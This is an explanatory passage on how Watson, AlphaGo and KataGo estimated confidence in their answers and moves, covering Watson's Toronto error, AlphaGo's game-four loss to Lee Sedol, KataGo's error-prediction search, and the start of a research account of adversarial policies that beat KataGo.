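A contestant on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* can choose not to answer, whereas a chess engine must move however it evaluates its position. The host reads out a clue, and the first of three players to press a buzzer may answer it. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the other two players a chance to answer. IBM built Watson to play this game, and in a two-game match broadcast in February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions.

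Watson had to find an answer and estimate the chance that it was right before the buzzers opened. It had one to six seconds to do this, and about three on average, according to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010).

### From a clue to a probability

One example is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson first analysed the wording to work out what kind of answer the clue asked for. It then searched its own store of encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles, since it had no access to the web during play. The search was deliberately broad, because Watson could not recover a right answer that it missed at this stage. It produced several hundred candidates, and for about 85% of questions the right answer was among the top 250. A quick filter then cut the list to roughly 100.

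Next, Watson gathered evidence for each candidate by adding it to the words of the clue and searching again. For Nixon, this could find the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs assessed the evidence. One counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, and another measured the longest stretches of similar text. Both gave Ford almost the same score as Nixon, since the passage contains both names. A third compared the grammar and put Nixon ahead, because he is the one pardoned. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a date check ruled out Thoreau, born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

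The scorers often ranked candidate answers differently. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores were higher for Bolivia, because the news had often covered its border dispute with Chile. Scores based on geographical evidence and closely matching passages were higher for Argentina, the right answer. The team trained a model on past questions to decide how much each kind of evidence should count. Gondek, Lally and colleagues report in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that the training set had about 25,000 *Jeopardy!* questions with known answers. These gave 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer, each with 550 numbers attached. The model was a logistic regression, the same formula that Kale fitted to language models, with these 550 numbers in place of the hidden representations. It converts a weighted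 sum of the numbers into a confidence, so that a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 2 gives 88%. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better.

Watson ranked the candidates by this number and gave the highest-ranked one as its answer, so the number determined both the answer and Watson's confidence in it. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* says that confidence rose as more algorithms independently reached the same answer. That is a fair simplification, but the weights came from past results, so one scorer with a good record could outweigh several poor ones.

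Some refinements made Watson's confidence score more informative. Watson compared each candidate's scores with those of its rivals for the same clue. If a clue called for a country, for example, being a country was strong evidence for a candidate when no rival was one, but meant little when most were. The model also used separate weights for puzzles, dates and clues that did not specify a type of answer. Gondek and colleagues found that such improvements together raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over all questions, and by 5.9 points on the 70% of questions where Watson was most confident.

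### How well the confidence worked

IBM usually tested the system by sorting questions by confidence, letting it answer only the top part of the list, and recording its precision, the percentage of those answers that were right. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of questions right if they answered them all. The first system's confidence carries no information, so its precision stays at 40% however many questions it skips. The second system's confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so it can answer half the questions and get 80% of them right. Only the order of the confidence scores affects the result, so the test measures discrimination.

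PIQUANT, an earlier IBM system, got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right, and only 47% of the 5% it was most confident about. The precision of a system that relied on plain text search barely changed as it answered more clues, so its confidence scores hardly distinguished good answers from bad ones. By the end of 2008, Watson reached about 70% precision on the 70% of clues it was most confident about, and by 2010 about 85%. Past winners of the show typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85% to 95% of those right. Their results are only loosely comparable with Watson's, because human players also had to win the race to the buzzer.

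These figures allow a rough estimate of AUROC. Ferrucci and colleagues report 67% accuracy on a different set of questions and call this nearly level with Watson's accuracy on unseen *Jeopardy!* clues. If Watson's accuracy on those clues was 68%, then out of 100 clues it would get about 60 of its 70 most confident answers right, but only 8 or 9 of the other 30. That split alone implies an AUROC of about 0.77, even if confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones within each group, so the true value was probably higher.

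There is less published evidence on Watson's calibration. IBM's papers report neither an expected calibration error (ECE) nor a Brier score. Chris Welty, a member of the team, said in the week of the broadcast that Watson was right half the time when it gave 50% confidence and 80% of the time when it gave 80%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) mention in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that it tended to be slightly overconfident around 50%. A small error there matters more than one at 95%, because most decisions about whether to buzz depended on whether Watson's confidence was above or below 50%.

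### Why the buzz threshold moved

When a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, the abstention rule sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Watson's default was close to this. Some former contestants who played practice games against Watson objected strongly that the threshold was too low.

Tesauro and colleagues argue that early in a game it was, if anything, too high. Points matter only because they help a player win, and silence has a cost, since an opponent may take the clue. Let $c$ be the player's confidence, $G$ the rise in the chance of winning after a right answer, and $N$ the change, a negative number, if the player stays silent. A wrong answer costs about $G$ and also leaves the clue to the opponents, which costs roughly another $N$. Buzzing is then better than silence when

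$$cG+(1-c)(N-G)\ge N, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c\ge\frac{G}{2G-N}.$$

The team simulated a first-round clue worth 1,000 dollars among average human players whose errors were independent. A right answer raised the chance of winning by 3.25 percentage points and staying silent lowered it by 0.96, so the confidence threshold for answering was $3.25/(6.5+0.96)$, or about 44%. They still thought 50% may have been prudent for Watson, because it was slightly overconfident in that range and its wrong answers there often revealed the right answer to the other players.

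Near the end of a game, the threshold could move much further. A player who enters the last round, Final Jeopardy, with more than twice the nearest rival's score can't lose, a lead called a lockout. Tesauro and colleagues calculated Watson's threshold for the last clue before that round, worth $2,000, when the human players had $13,000 and $6,600.

| Watson's score | Confidence needed to buzz | Reason |
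|---|---|---|
| Just under 13,000 | 12% | A right answer takes the lead |
| Just over 13,000 | 65% | A wrong answer gives the lead away |
| 23,000 | Never buzz | Even a right answer would not produce a lockout |
| 25,000 | Any | A right answer wins the game, and a wrong one costs nothing that matters |

An answer with 40% confidence would therefore justify buzzing at 25,000 but not at 23,000. Late in a game, the strategy program had to start calculating before the answer and its confidence arrived, so it worked out whether to buzz at every level of confidence, in steps of one percentage point. Separate code in Watson compared the confidence with the threshold, so a low figure reliably led to silence. The language models in Wang and colleagues' experiment lacked this control.

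Watson's confidence also affected how quickly it buzzed. Markoff (2011), reporting from IBM's laboratory in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, wrote that Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds of the signal when its confidence was high, but took longer when it was lower. Human players were therefore more likely to buzz first when Watson was unsure of its answer.

### A wager on a clue not yet seen

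Each game has three hidden clues called Daily Doubles. Only the player who uncovers one may answer it, and that player must choose a stake before seeing the clue. When Watson decided whether to buzz, it had already found an answer and could estimate how likely that answer was to be right, which is called retrospective confidence. A Daily Double stake required prospective confidence, an estimate made before seeing the clue, which Watson based only on its record in the category. A model trained on thousands of past categories used the number of earlier clues Watson had got right and wrong to calculate its probability of success. The highest value was 75%, after four right answers out of four.

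The other ingredient was the chance of winning from any given set of scores. The team built a simulator of the game from about 3,000 past episodes and trained a neural network on millions of simulated games, much as Go programmers train a value network. If $p$ is the confidence in the category, $S$ is Watson's score and $V$ is the network's estimate of its chance of winning, a stake of $b$ is worth

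$$E(b)=p\,V(S+b)+(1-p)\,V(S-b).$$

In an old episode with human players, a contestant with 10,400 dollars bet 1,000 against opponents who had 11,400 and 9,400. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that this left the contestant a 39% chance of winning the game after a right answer and 31% after a wrong one. Betting everything would have made those chances 70% and 3%. If the contestant had a 70% chance of answering correctly, the small bet gave an overall chance of winning of $0.7\times39+0.3\times31=36.6\%$, and the full bet would have given $0.7\times70+0.3\times3=49.9\%$. The full bet is better whenever the chance of a right answer is above about 47%.

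Watson faced a similar choice of stake in a practice game. It had 11,000 dollars and each opponent had 4,200. It had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so its confidence was 75%. The formula put the best stake at about 9,300 dollars. At 45% confidence the best stake would have been the minimum of 5 dollars, and at 85% it would have been the full 11,000.

Watson actually staked 6,700, because the team did not fully trust the formula. The network, the simulator and the confidence estimate could all be wrong, so the program penalised risky stakes and limited how much a wrong answer could reduce the chance of winning. This caution lowered Watson's estimated chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%. Watson answered correctly, but if it had been wrong, the caution would have saved more than 10 percentage points of its chance of winning.

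Tesauro and colleagues also measured how much Watson's confidence estimates improved its betting. With the team's older betting rules, which ignored confidence, Watson won 61% of simulated games. The neural network raised this to 64% when it assumed the same confidence for every Daily Double, and to 67% when it used Watson's confidence in the category. Half the improvement therefore came from forecasting whether Watson was about to make a mistake, although the forecast affected only one or two decisions a game. The simulator was a reasonable guide to real play. It predicted that Watson would win 72% of its practice games against former champions, and Watson won 39 of 55 (71%).

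### The Toronto answer

In Final Jeopardy, the players see the category and write down a wager before they see the clue. They then have 30 seconds to write an answer. In the first game of the televised match, the category was "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????". The correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

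| | Score before | Stake | Answer | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 36,681 | 947 | Toronto | 35,734 |
| Rutter | 5,400 | 5,000 | Chicago | 10,400 |
| Jennings | 2,400 | 2,400 | Chicago | 4,800 |

Many viewers wondered how a machine could overlook the name of the category. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Markoff that the answers in past categories with such titles had included countries, European cities, people and mayors. He said that "we had very little confidence that that's the distinguishing feature". The journalist Stephen Baker, who followed the project for a book, gives an example in Roell's *The best books on Watson*. A clue in a category on American novelists might describe a masterpiece featuring Holden Caulfield, and the right answer would be *The Catcher in the Rye*, not J. D. Salinger. A rule that the answer must match the category would reject the right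 answer to such clues.

The wording of the clue made things worse because it referred to the answer only as "its", like the roughly 12% of clues that never state what type of answer is required. Renewable Language (2011) quotes an IBM explanation that Watson would have given American cities much more weight if the clue itself had asked for a US city. Toronto also has links to the United States. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* reports that Ferrucci pointed to a Toronto in Illinois and to the Canadian city's baseball team, which plays in the American League. Toronto's airports do not fit the clue well, though. Brad Ideas' *Watson, come here, I want you* notes that one is officially named after Billy Bishop, a hero of the First World War.

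Watson's confidence in Toronto was only 14%, with Chicago second at 11%, according to an article by Baker that Mind Matters (2019) quotes. On an ordinary clue, Watson would not have buzzed. In Final Jeopardy it had to write something, and the five question marks showed its low confidence. Baker told Roell that IBM had once considered having Watson answer "I don't know" in such cases, to avoid an embarrassing guess.

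Press reports attributed the small stake to this doubt. One, quoted in Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2*, says the machine bet less than 1,000 dollars because it knew it was unsure of the answer. But Watson had to choose the stake before it saw the clue, so the 14% cannot have influenced the bet. Tesauro and colleagues report that the bet was influenced by a separate model's estimate of Watson's chance of success, based only on the category title. The model was trained on Watson's results in thousands of past Final Jeopardy categories, and they name US Cities among the categories where its estimate was unusually low. The category title therefore helped this model predict that Watson's answer would probably be wrong, even though it had little influence on which answer Watson chose. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* gives Watson's confidence as about 30%, which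 conflicts with the 14% unless the higher figure was the estimate for the category.

Watson's lead was also a reason to bet little. Rutter could reach at most 10,800 dollars, so Watson was certain to lead after the first game if it made a small bet, and Ferrucci gave this as a reason for its caution. It is unclear how much of that caution came from the lead and how much from the category. Watson earned 41,413 dollars in the second game, and the final totals were 77,147 for Watson, 24,000 for Jennings and 21,600 for Rutter. Watson would still have won if it had lost everything on Toronto, provided that the rest of the match had gone the same way.

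Even so, of the systems in this history, Watson is the clearest case of a machine limiting the damage from an error it could not avoid. It estimated a low chance of answering correctly before it saw the clue and had low confidence in its answer afterwards, and it lost less than 3% of its score. The low confidence reflected weak evidence for every candidate answer, and Watson never established that Toronto was in the wrong country.

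### Mistakes it was confident about

Earlier the same evening, Watson made a similar mistake, but without low confidence to signal it. A clue about art thefts called for a period of art, but Watson buzzed and named an artist. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* notes that the right answer was on Watson's list, but with a low probability. Like Toronto, the artist was the wrong type of answer. The evidence for Toronto was weak and confidence was low, but the artist's name must have fitted the other details of the clue well enough to raise Watson's confidence above the buzz threshold.

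On the first night, Watson answered "1920s" to a clue about a decade just after Jennings had given the same answer and the host had ruled it wrong. Watson could not hear its opponents, as Lenchner explains in *Knowing what it knows*, so Jennings's mistake did not lower its confidence. A human player would have taken the mistake into account. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that a contestant's confidence should drop from 80% to about 50% after both opponents have answered wrongly, because people tend to miss the same clues.

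A calibrated system is expected to make a few confident errors. In the second round of the first game, Watson won the buzzer on 24 of the 30 clues and missed only the art clue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011). Such errors fit the overall figures, but a player relying on Watson's confidence would have had no warning of them. Watson was also right when its confidence was low. It answered one Daily Double correctly at 32% confidence, well below its threshold for buzzing, by guessing that the Lion of Nimrud had gone missing from a museum in Baghdad.

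### The need for past questions

Watson's confidence depended on the show's long history. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, note that the clues used to set its weights had all aired already. Its forecasts for Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy were based on past categories, and its simulator on past episodes. All of this material came from games played under nearly the same rules. IBM and the producers also agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound or required the host to explain special instructions.

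Watson's performance fell when the questions changed. In 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues tried its underlying system on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a research competition whose questions were much simpler in form. The system got 51% of them right unmodified, and 67% after the team had adapted it and trained its ranking model on questions from the competition. Some of the gain came from new components rather than the training questions. But a scorer trained to weigh evidence for one kind of question still needed marked examples of the other kind to work as well on it.

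Final Jeopardy clues differ from ordinary *Jeopardy!* clues in topic and complexity, and each game has only one. Gondek and colleagues had too few to train a full model, so they took the weights learned from ordinary clues and adjusted them using the Final Jeopardy examples. The Toronto clue was a Final Jeopardy clue, so Watson had relatively little training data for clues of its kind.

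## AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in game four

Unlike Watson, whose confidence was already low when it wrote "Toronto", AlphaGo still gave itself a high chance of winning when it made the move that lost it game four, and its estimate fell only eight moves later. AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth. In the fourth, on 13 March, it played Black and held a strong position until move 78, counting both players' moves.

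### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a policy network that selects the next move and a value network that predicts the winner. The policy network was first trained on the games of strong human players. During a game, it gave every legal move a probability, and these probabilities guided the search, which made the final choice.

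Each path through the tree began at the current position. At every position along the way, the program followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of earlier paths through move $a$, from the point of view of the player making it. $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of earlier visits to the position, $n(a)$ is the number of those visits that continued with $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. When a path reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it by blending the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

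Suppose two replies by the opponent have the same average value so far, but the policy network gives one a probability of 50% and the other 0.01%. The formula keeps their bonuses roughly equal, so the first reply gets about 5,000 visits for each visit to the second. A single visit evaluates only the position just after the reply. If the reply's strength becomes clear only several moves later, that evaluation will probably look ordinary and the search will turn to other moves. Deep Blue's designers guarded against this kind of oversight by searching every line to the same minimum depth.

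A low probability delays the search of a move without ruling it out. AlphaGo's move 37 in game two astonished the commentators. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human. Presumably its first few visits in the search went well and led to more. But move 37 was AlphaGo's own next move, and every search path begins with a candidate for that move. An opponent's reply lies further down the tree, where it and its alternatives share fewer paths. Google DeepMind gives the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's move 78.

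### From move 78 to the resignation

Lee had taken territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, planning to invade it late. His 78th move was a wedge, a white stone placed between two black ones in the middle of the board. In the table, letters mark columns and numbers mark rows.

| Move | Stone | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | White L11 | Lee wedges into the centre |
| 79 | Black K10 | AlphaGo makes its mistake, with its estimate at about 70% |
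| 80–82 | White M10, Black L12, White K12 | Lee follows up strongly |
| 83–86 | Black N8, White O9, Black P8, White P9 | The fight spreads to the right, and AlphaGo's moves are reasonable |
| 87 | Black Q9 | AlphaGo's estimate dives, and it plays a threat that does not work |
| 92 | White J11 | Lee is now ahead |
| 105 | Black L7 | AlphaGo makes what the professional An Younggil considered the final losing move |
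| 161 | Black A12 | AlphaGo plays another threat that does not work |
| 180 | White K4 | AlphaGo resigns, which it did when its estimate fell below 20% |

According to 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had become confused on move 87. He then clarified that the mistake was on move 79 and that AlphaGo had only realised this around move 87. Anyone following AlphaGo's estimate of its chances alone would naturally have placed the error at move 87.

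Demis Hassabis explained that by "thought" and "realisation", "I just mean the output of #AlphaGo value net", which was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87 (quoted in NPR, 2016). It is not clear whether he meant the network's output for the position on the board or an average over the search. Either way, nothing in his account suggests that AlphaGo went back to move 79 and found a fault in it. The estimate fell because later positions looked worse, and people traced the problem back to move 79. The pattern resembles the horizon effect in chess, where a program's score stays high until the damage comes within reach of its search.

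AlphaGo also spent only its usual minute or so on move 79, but longer on move 87. These times come from a chart cited by a Go player in the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, where Solomon and Kirby debate the move with other players. The pattern would fit a rule like Deep Blue's panic time, which extended the search when the score dropped. Such a rule could not help at move 79, because the score had not dropped yet.

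The policy network had given Lee's move a probability of 1 in 10,000, which might also have helped. AlphaGo could have searched for longer after such a surprising move, much as people usually stop to think. How useful this signal would have been depends on how often strong players make moves with such low predicted probabilities, and how many of those moves are harmless. The player who cited the chart doubted that a few more minutes would have been enough, since AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning took eight more moves to fall.

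### Whether the wedge worked

Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated on the match in English, called move 78 "really brilliant" after the game and said it had enabled Lee to win, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). By the next day, he had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the move "didn't actually work" (Garlock, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, 2016). The move won the game because AlphaGo answered it badly, and senior members of the DeepMind team, who had gone over the game with Redmond, were still trying to understand why.

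The forum players had a better answer for Black at L10, the point directly below Lee's stone. One of them had heard that the champions Gu Li and Ke Jie found variations that favoured Lee, but Solomon replied that neither had looked at L10 in his broadcast. The move was evidently hard to find: according to another participant, An Younggil said he hadn't seen it while watching. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), on the review site AI Sensei, analysed the game with KataGo, a later and much stronger program. It reported that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after the wedge. The review gives little analysis to support this conclusion, but it agrees with Redmond and is based on a program's evaluation rather than a human player's.

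If Redmond is right, AlphaGo's 70% may have been a fair estimate of the position before move 79, since Black was ahead as long as it found the right reply. In that case, AlphaGo's error was to give K10 a value that only a better move deserved, and its estimate then stayed too high as its position worsened. Calibration tests would hardly detect this, because a program calibrated at 70% is expected to lose three such games in ten, whatever the cause.

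Redmond's finding also changes what the 1 in 10,000 probability can explain. It explains why AlphaGo had not prepared for the wedge, but once the stone was on the board, the search started from the new position and depended on how the networks evaluated the moves from 79 onwards. The low probability could still have done some harm indirectly. Go programs can reuse the part of the search tree that follows the opponent's actual move, so they have already done much of the analysis when the opponent plays an expected reply. For the wedge, AlphaGo would have had almost none to reuse. A forum participant suggested that this made its one-minute analysis for move 79 weaker than usual, which is plausible but would need the program's search records to confirm.

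### DeepMind's explanation and repair

After the loss, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so the team could look for bugs, according to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025). beSUCCESS quotes him as saying that day that AlphaGo learned from playing itself, "so it's hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". He added that internal evaluations alone are a poor way to find such weaknesses. Self-play may hide Stockfish's trouble with fortresses in the same way.

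Second-hand accounts give a more specific explanation. Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, reportedly told an audience in the Netherlands in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness and that the revised program kept Black's advantage after move 78. In this version, the policy network had failed to guide the search to the right continuation, which fits Redmond's analysis well. But according to the same accounts, the value network did not rate Lee's move as likely. Rating how likely a move is was the policy network's job, so something has probably been lost in the retelling. DeepMind's page on AlphaGo gives the probability of move 78 but no reason for the bad reply, and its match report, Hassabis's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), records a mistake at move 79 without explaining it.

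Silver later discussed this class of error, which he called delusions. In an interview quoted in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, he argued that the only way to remove errors from a complex system is to let it correct them itself, in this case through more reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by playing and learning from the results. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned entirely from self-play, won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. This approach reduces the number of mistakes but does not give the program a warning for those that remain.

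### Why AlphaGo played badly once it was behind

AlphaGo's moves got worse after its estimate of its winning chances had become more accurate. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) notes that it played some strange moves late in the game, when its estimate put it behind, and that these moves lost points. This was partly because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. A program that is ahead can give up a few points for safety, as AlphaGo did with some slack-looking moves in earlier games. When it is behind, sound moves lead to a narrow but near-certain defeat, and losing by half a point counts the same as losing by thirty.

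In *Wishful Thinking* (2016), Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, explains how averaging makes this worse. He points to moves 87 and 161, both threats with an easy answer. Monte Carlo tree search spends some of its paths on other replies, in which the opponent ignores the threat and the program wins, and these paths raise the average.

Suppose that 5% of the paths ignore the threat, and that answering it leaves the program slightly worse off than a quiet move would.

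| | Quiet move | Threat, if answered | Threat, if ignored | Threat, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program behind | 15% | 12% | 95% | about 16% |
| Program ahead | 80% | 76% | 99% | about 77% |

The program plays the quiet move when it is ahead and the pointless threat when it is behind, because a blunder by the opponent can raise a low estimate much more than a high one. With minimax, the program would value the threat at 12% and reject it. Searching more also helps. If the opponent ignores the threat in only 1% of the paths, the threat's average drops to about 13% and the quiet move scores higher.

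Kierulf was writing on the day of the game, without AlphaGo's search data, so his diagnosis is an informed guess. He mentions that SmartGo credits the losing side with a few extra points, so that the program keeps looking for solid moves and stays close enough to benefit from a mistake. He thought this remedy would not suit AlphaGo, whose value network had learned to predict who would win, not by how much.

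### The same estimate in games two and five

One loss is weak evidence of how reliable AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning is in general. In game two, which AlphaGo won, the estimate did better than the experts. Hassabis said afterwards that the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning, while AlphaGo's estimate rose steadily through the second half.

Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, reviewed game five for DeepMind in *Challenge Match* (Fan, 2016). On move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, and Fan wondered whether it had made another critical blunder. He checked the data and found that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had barely moved. He concluded that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". In his view the exchange was poor, but AlphaGo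 was not behind on the board as a whole. The estimate passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144, and Lee resigned after move 280. In both games AlphaGo played a move that strong players regard as a mistake, and its estimate stayed level. The mistake was disastrous only in game four, and nobody could have known that from the estimate alone.

Game four shows that a program of this strength can make a decisive error without any fall in its estimated chance of winning. It can't show how often this happens, because five games are far too few to measure calibration and Lee was searching for a weakness. The later attacks that produce the same late collapse in KataGo on demand also came from opponents searching for a weakness.

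## KataGo, a Go program trained to predict its own error

AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning, but not how reliable that estimate was in the current position. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019, estimates both. Like AlphaGo, it combines tree search with a neural network, but it learns from games against itself, and it is far stronger than any human player. Since June 2021, its search has also used a forecast of the likely error in each of the network's evaluations.

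### What the error output predicts

In training, KataGo plays itself and records the conclusion of its search at each turn. This makes it possible to compare the network's first estimate of a position with what the searches concluded over the next several turns. KataGo's documentation defines the reference value for turn $t$ as a weighted average,

$$T_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^{k}S_{t+k},$$

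where $S_{t+k}$ is the search's estimate $k$ turns later and $\lambda$ is about 5/6 on a full-size board. The current turn gets a weight of 1/6, the next turn 5/36, and so on, so that the average covers roughly the next six turns. One output of the network, $v_t$, predicts $T_t$. The error output predicts

$$(v_t-T_t)^2,$$

the squared difference between that prediction and what the searches went on to find. A second pair of outputs does the same for the margin in points.

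Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance of winning. For the first three turns the searches also give 70%, but then they find a problem and drop to 20%. Those three turns carry 42% of the weight, so the reference value is about 41%. The network's estimate is therefore off by 29 percentage points, a squared error of 0.084. From many such examples, the network can learn what positions tend to look like before its estimate proves wrong.

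Training a network to predict its own error could make it evaluate positions worse, because changing either the prediction or the estimate $v_t$ can close the gap between predicted and actual error. If the predicted error were too large, the network could improve its training score by making $v_t$ less accurate. KataGo prevents this by treating $v_t$ as a fixed number when it trains the error output. Programmers call this stopping the gradient, because the gradient determines how each part of a network changes during training. KataGo also uses a loss function that limits the influence of extreme cases, since squaring an already squared error would otherwise let a few very large errors dominate.

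According to the documentation, the predicted error is low in calm positions where many moves are about equally good, as in most openings. It jumps when a fight breaks out, stays high while the tactics are unresolved, and falls again afterwards. This description comes from looking at positions by hand, so it is weaker evidence than a calibration test.

Anyone can read the number, which KataGo's *Releases* page describes as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty about a position. The guide to KataGo's analysis engine specifies that the estimate applies before any search, so it is a warning given in advance.

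The warning covers only a short period, though. AlphaGo's estimate took eight moves to fall after its mistake in game four. If an estimate drops from 70% to 20% after eight turns, the low values have only 23% of the weight, and the formula gives an error of 12 points instead of 50. If the drop comes after thirty turns, the low values have less than half a percent of the weight, and the formula gives almost no error.

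### Counting an evaluation as a fraction of a playout

In ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, every path through the tree, or playout, counts equally towards the average for a move. KataGo gives less weight to playouts with larger predicted errors.

In a simplified example, an evaluation with a predicted error of 10 points counts as one playout, and doubling the predicted error halves the weight. A search has evaluated two positions that follow from the same move.

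| | Estimated chance of winning | Predicted error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved fight | 80% | 20 points | 0.5 |
| Quiet position | 50% | 5 points | 2 |

A plain average gives the move 65%. The weighted average is $(0.5\times80+2\times50)/2.5=56\%$, because the 80% figure comes from a position in which the network tends to be wrong and so counts for less. KataGo adds a small baseline to every predicted error so that one evaluation with a very low predicted error doesn't dominate the average.

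The weights also affect where the search goes next. A move whose playouts each count as a fraction of one appears less explored than it is, so the search visits it more. KataGo can therefore search a doubtful line more before its score drops, whereas Deep Blue extended its search after a drop.

*KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (lightvector, 2021), the release announcement, gives the improvement in the search as "75ish Elo". Lightvector is Wu's online name. A lead of 75 points on the Elo rating scale corresponds to winning about 61% of games. But the release also contained a second change, which made the search explore more widely when the results of its playouts varied a lot. The documentation gives only a combined figure for the two changes, which drops to about 50 Elo, or 57% of games, when the older version has its best possible settings. Error prediction probably makes KataGo stronger, but the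 published figures can't show by how much.

Since 2023, KataGo has also used its error forecast to train an extra policy output. This output learns mainly from positions where the result over the next few turns was surprisingly good for the player to move. KataGo measures surprise by dividing the improvement by the predicted error. A result 20 points better than expected counts as two units if the predicted error was 10 points, but only two thirds of a unit if it was 30 points. Ignoring a similar term for the score, the first example gets a training weight of about 0.82 and the second 0.08. Using this output to suggest moves adds something like 40 to 90 Elo, perhaps because it leads the search to strong moves that the ordinary policy output underrates.

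KataGo's documentation shows a position in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%, slightly lower than the 0.01% that AlphaGo's policy network gave Lee Sedol's wedge.

### Correcting errors that recur during a search

The error output predicts how large an error is, but not whether the estimate is too high or too low. KataGo has a separate method for errors that recur in the same direction within a single search.

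Suppose the network overrates a certain capturing tactic. Each time the search reaches it, the network estimates a 70% chance of winning, but a few moves deeper the search finds that the tactic fails and the true figure is nearer 40%. The same tactic can arise in hundreds of branches, because the players may first exchange moves elsewhere on the board. An ordinary search would have to rediscover the failure in every branch.

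KataGo groups positions by the last two moves and the pattern of stones in the five-by-five area around the latest one. For each group, it keeps an average $b$ of how far the network's estimates have exceeded the results of deeper search. It then replaces a new estimate $v$ from the same group with

$$v-0.35\,b.$$

If $b$ is 30 points and the network gives the next such position 72%, the search uses 61.5%. The correction is only partial because the surroundings may have changed enough to make the tactic work. The gain is 30 to 60 Elo according to the documentation, and 20 to 50 according to KataGo's release notes from when the method was new.

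A related feature carries findings from one position to another when a person uses KataGo to review a game. If the user steps forward until the program finds a good move that it had overlooked, and then steps back, KataGo can keep what it found and is more likely to find the move from the earlier position. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) lists this as an experimental option, added in October 2025 and off by default. A similar feature would have helped to find AlphaGo's mistake in game four. Both methods need a search to uncover the error at least once.

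### The cyclic attack

In self-play, KataGo only meets opponents that play like itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. They call it an adversary and trained it as follows:

1. The adversary started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
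2. When it searched ahead, it took its opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network. A move that any competent player would punish could therefore look excellent, provided that KataGo would answer it badly.
3. The researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

Their first adversary beat KataGo running without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a second adversary, which found a much more serious weakness with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

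A Go player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed ring, typically around some of the adversary's own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them.

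The amount of search is measured in visits, one for each playout. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

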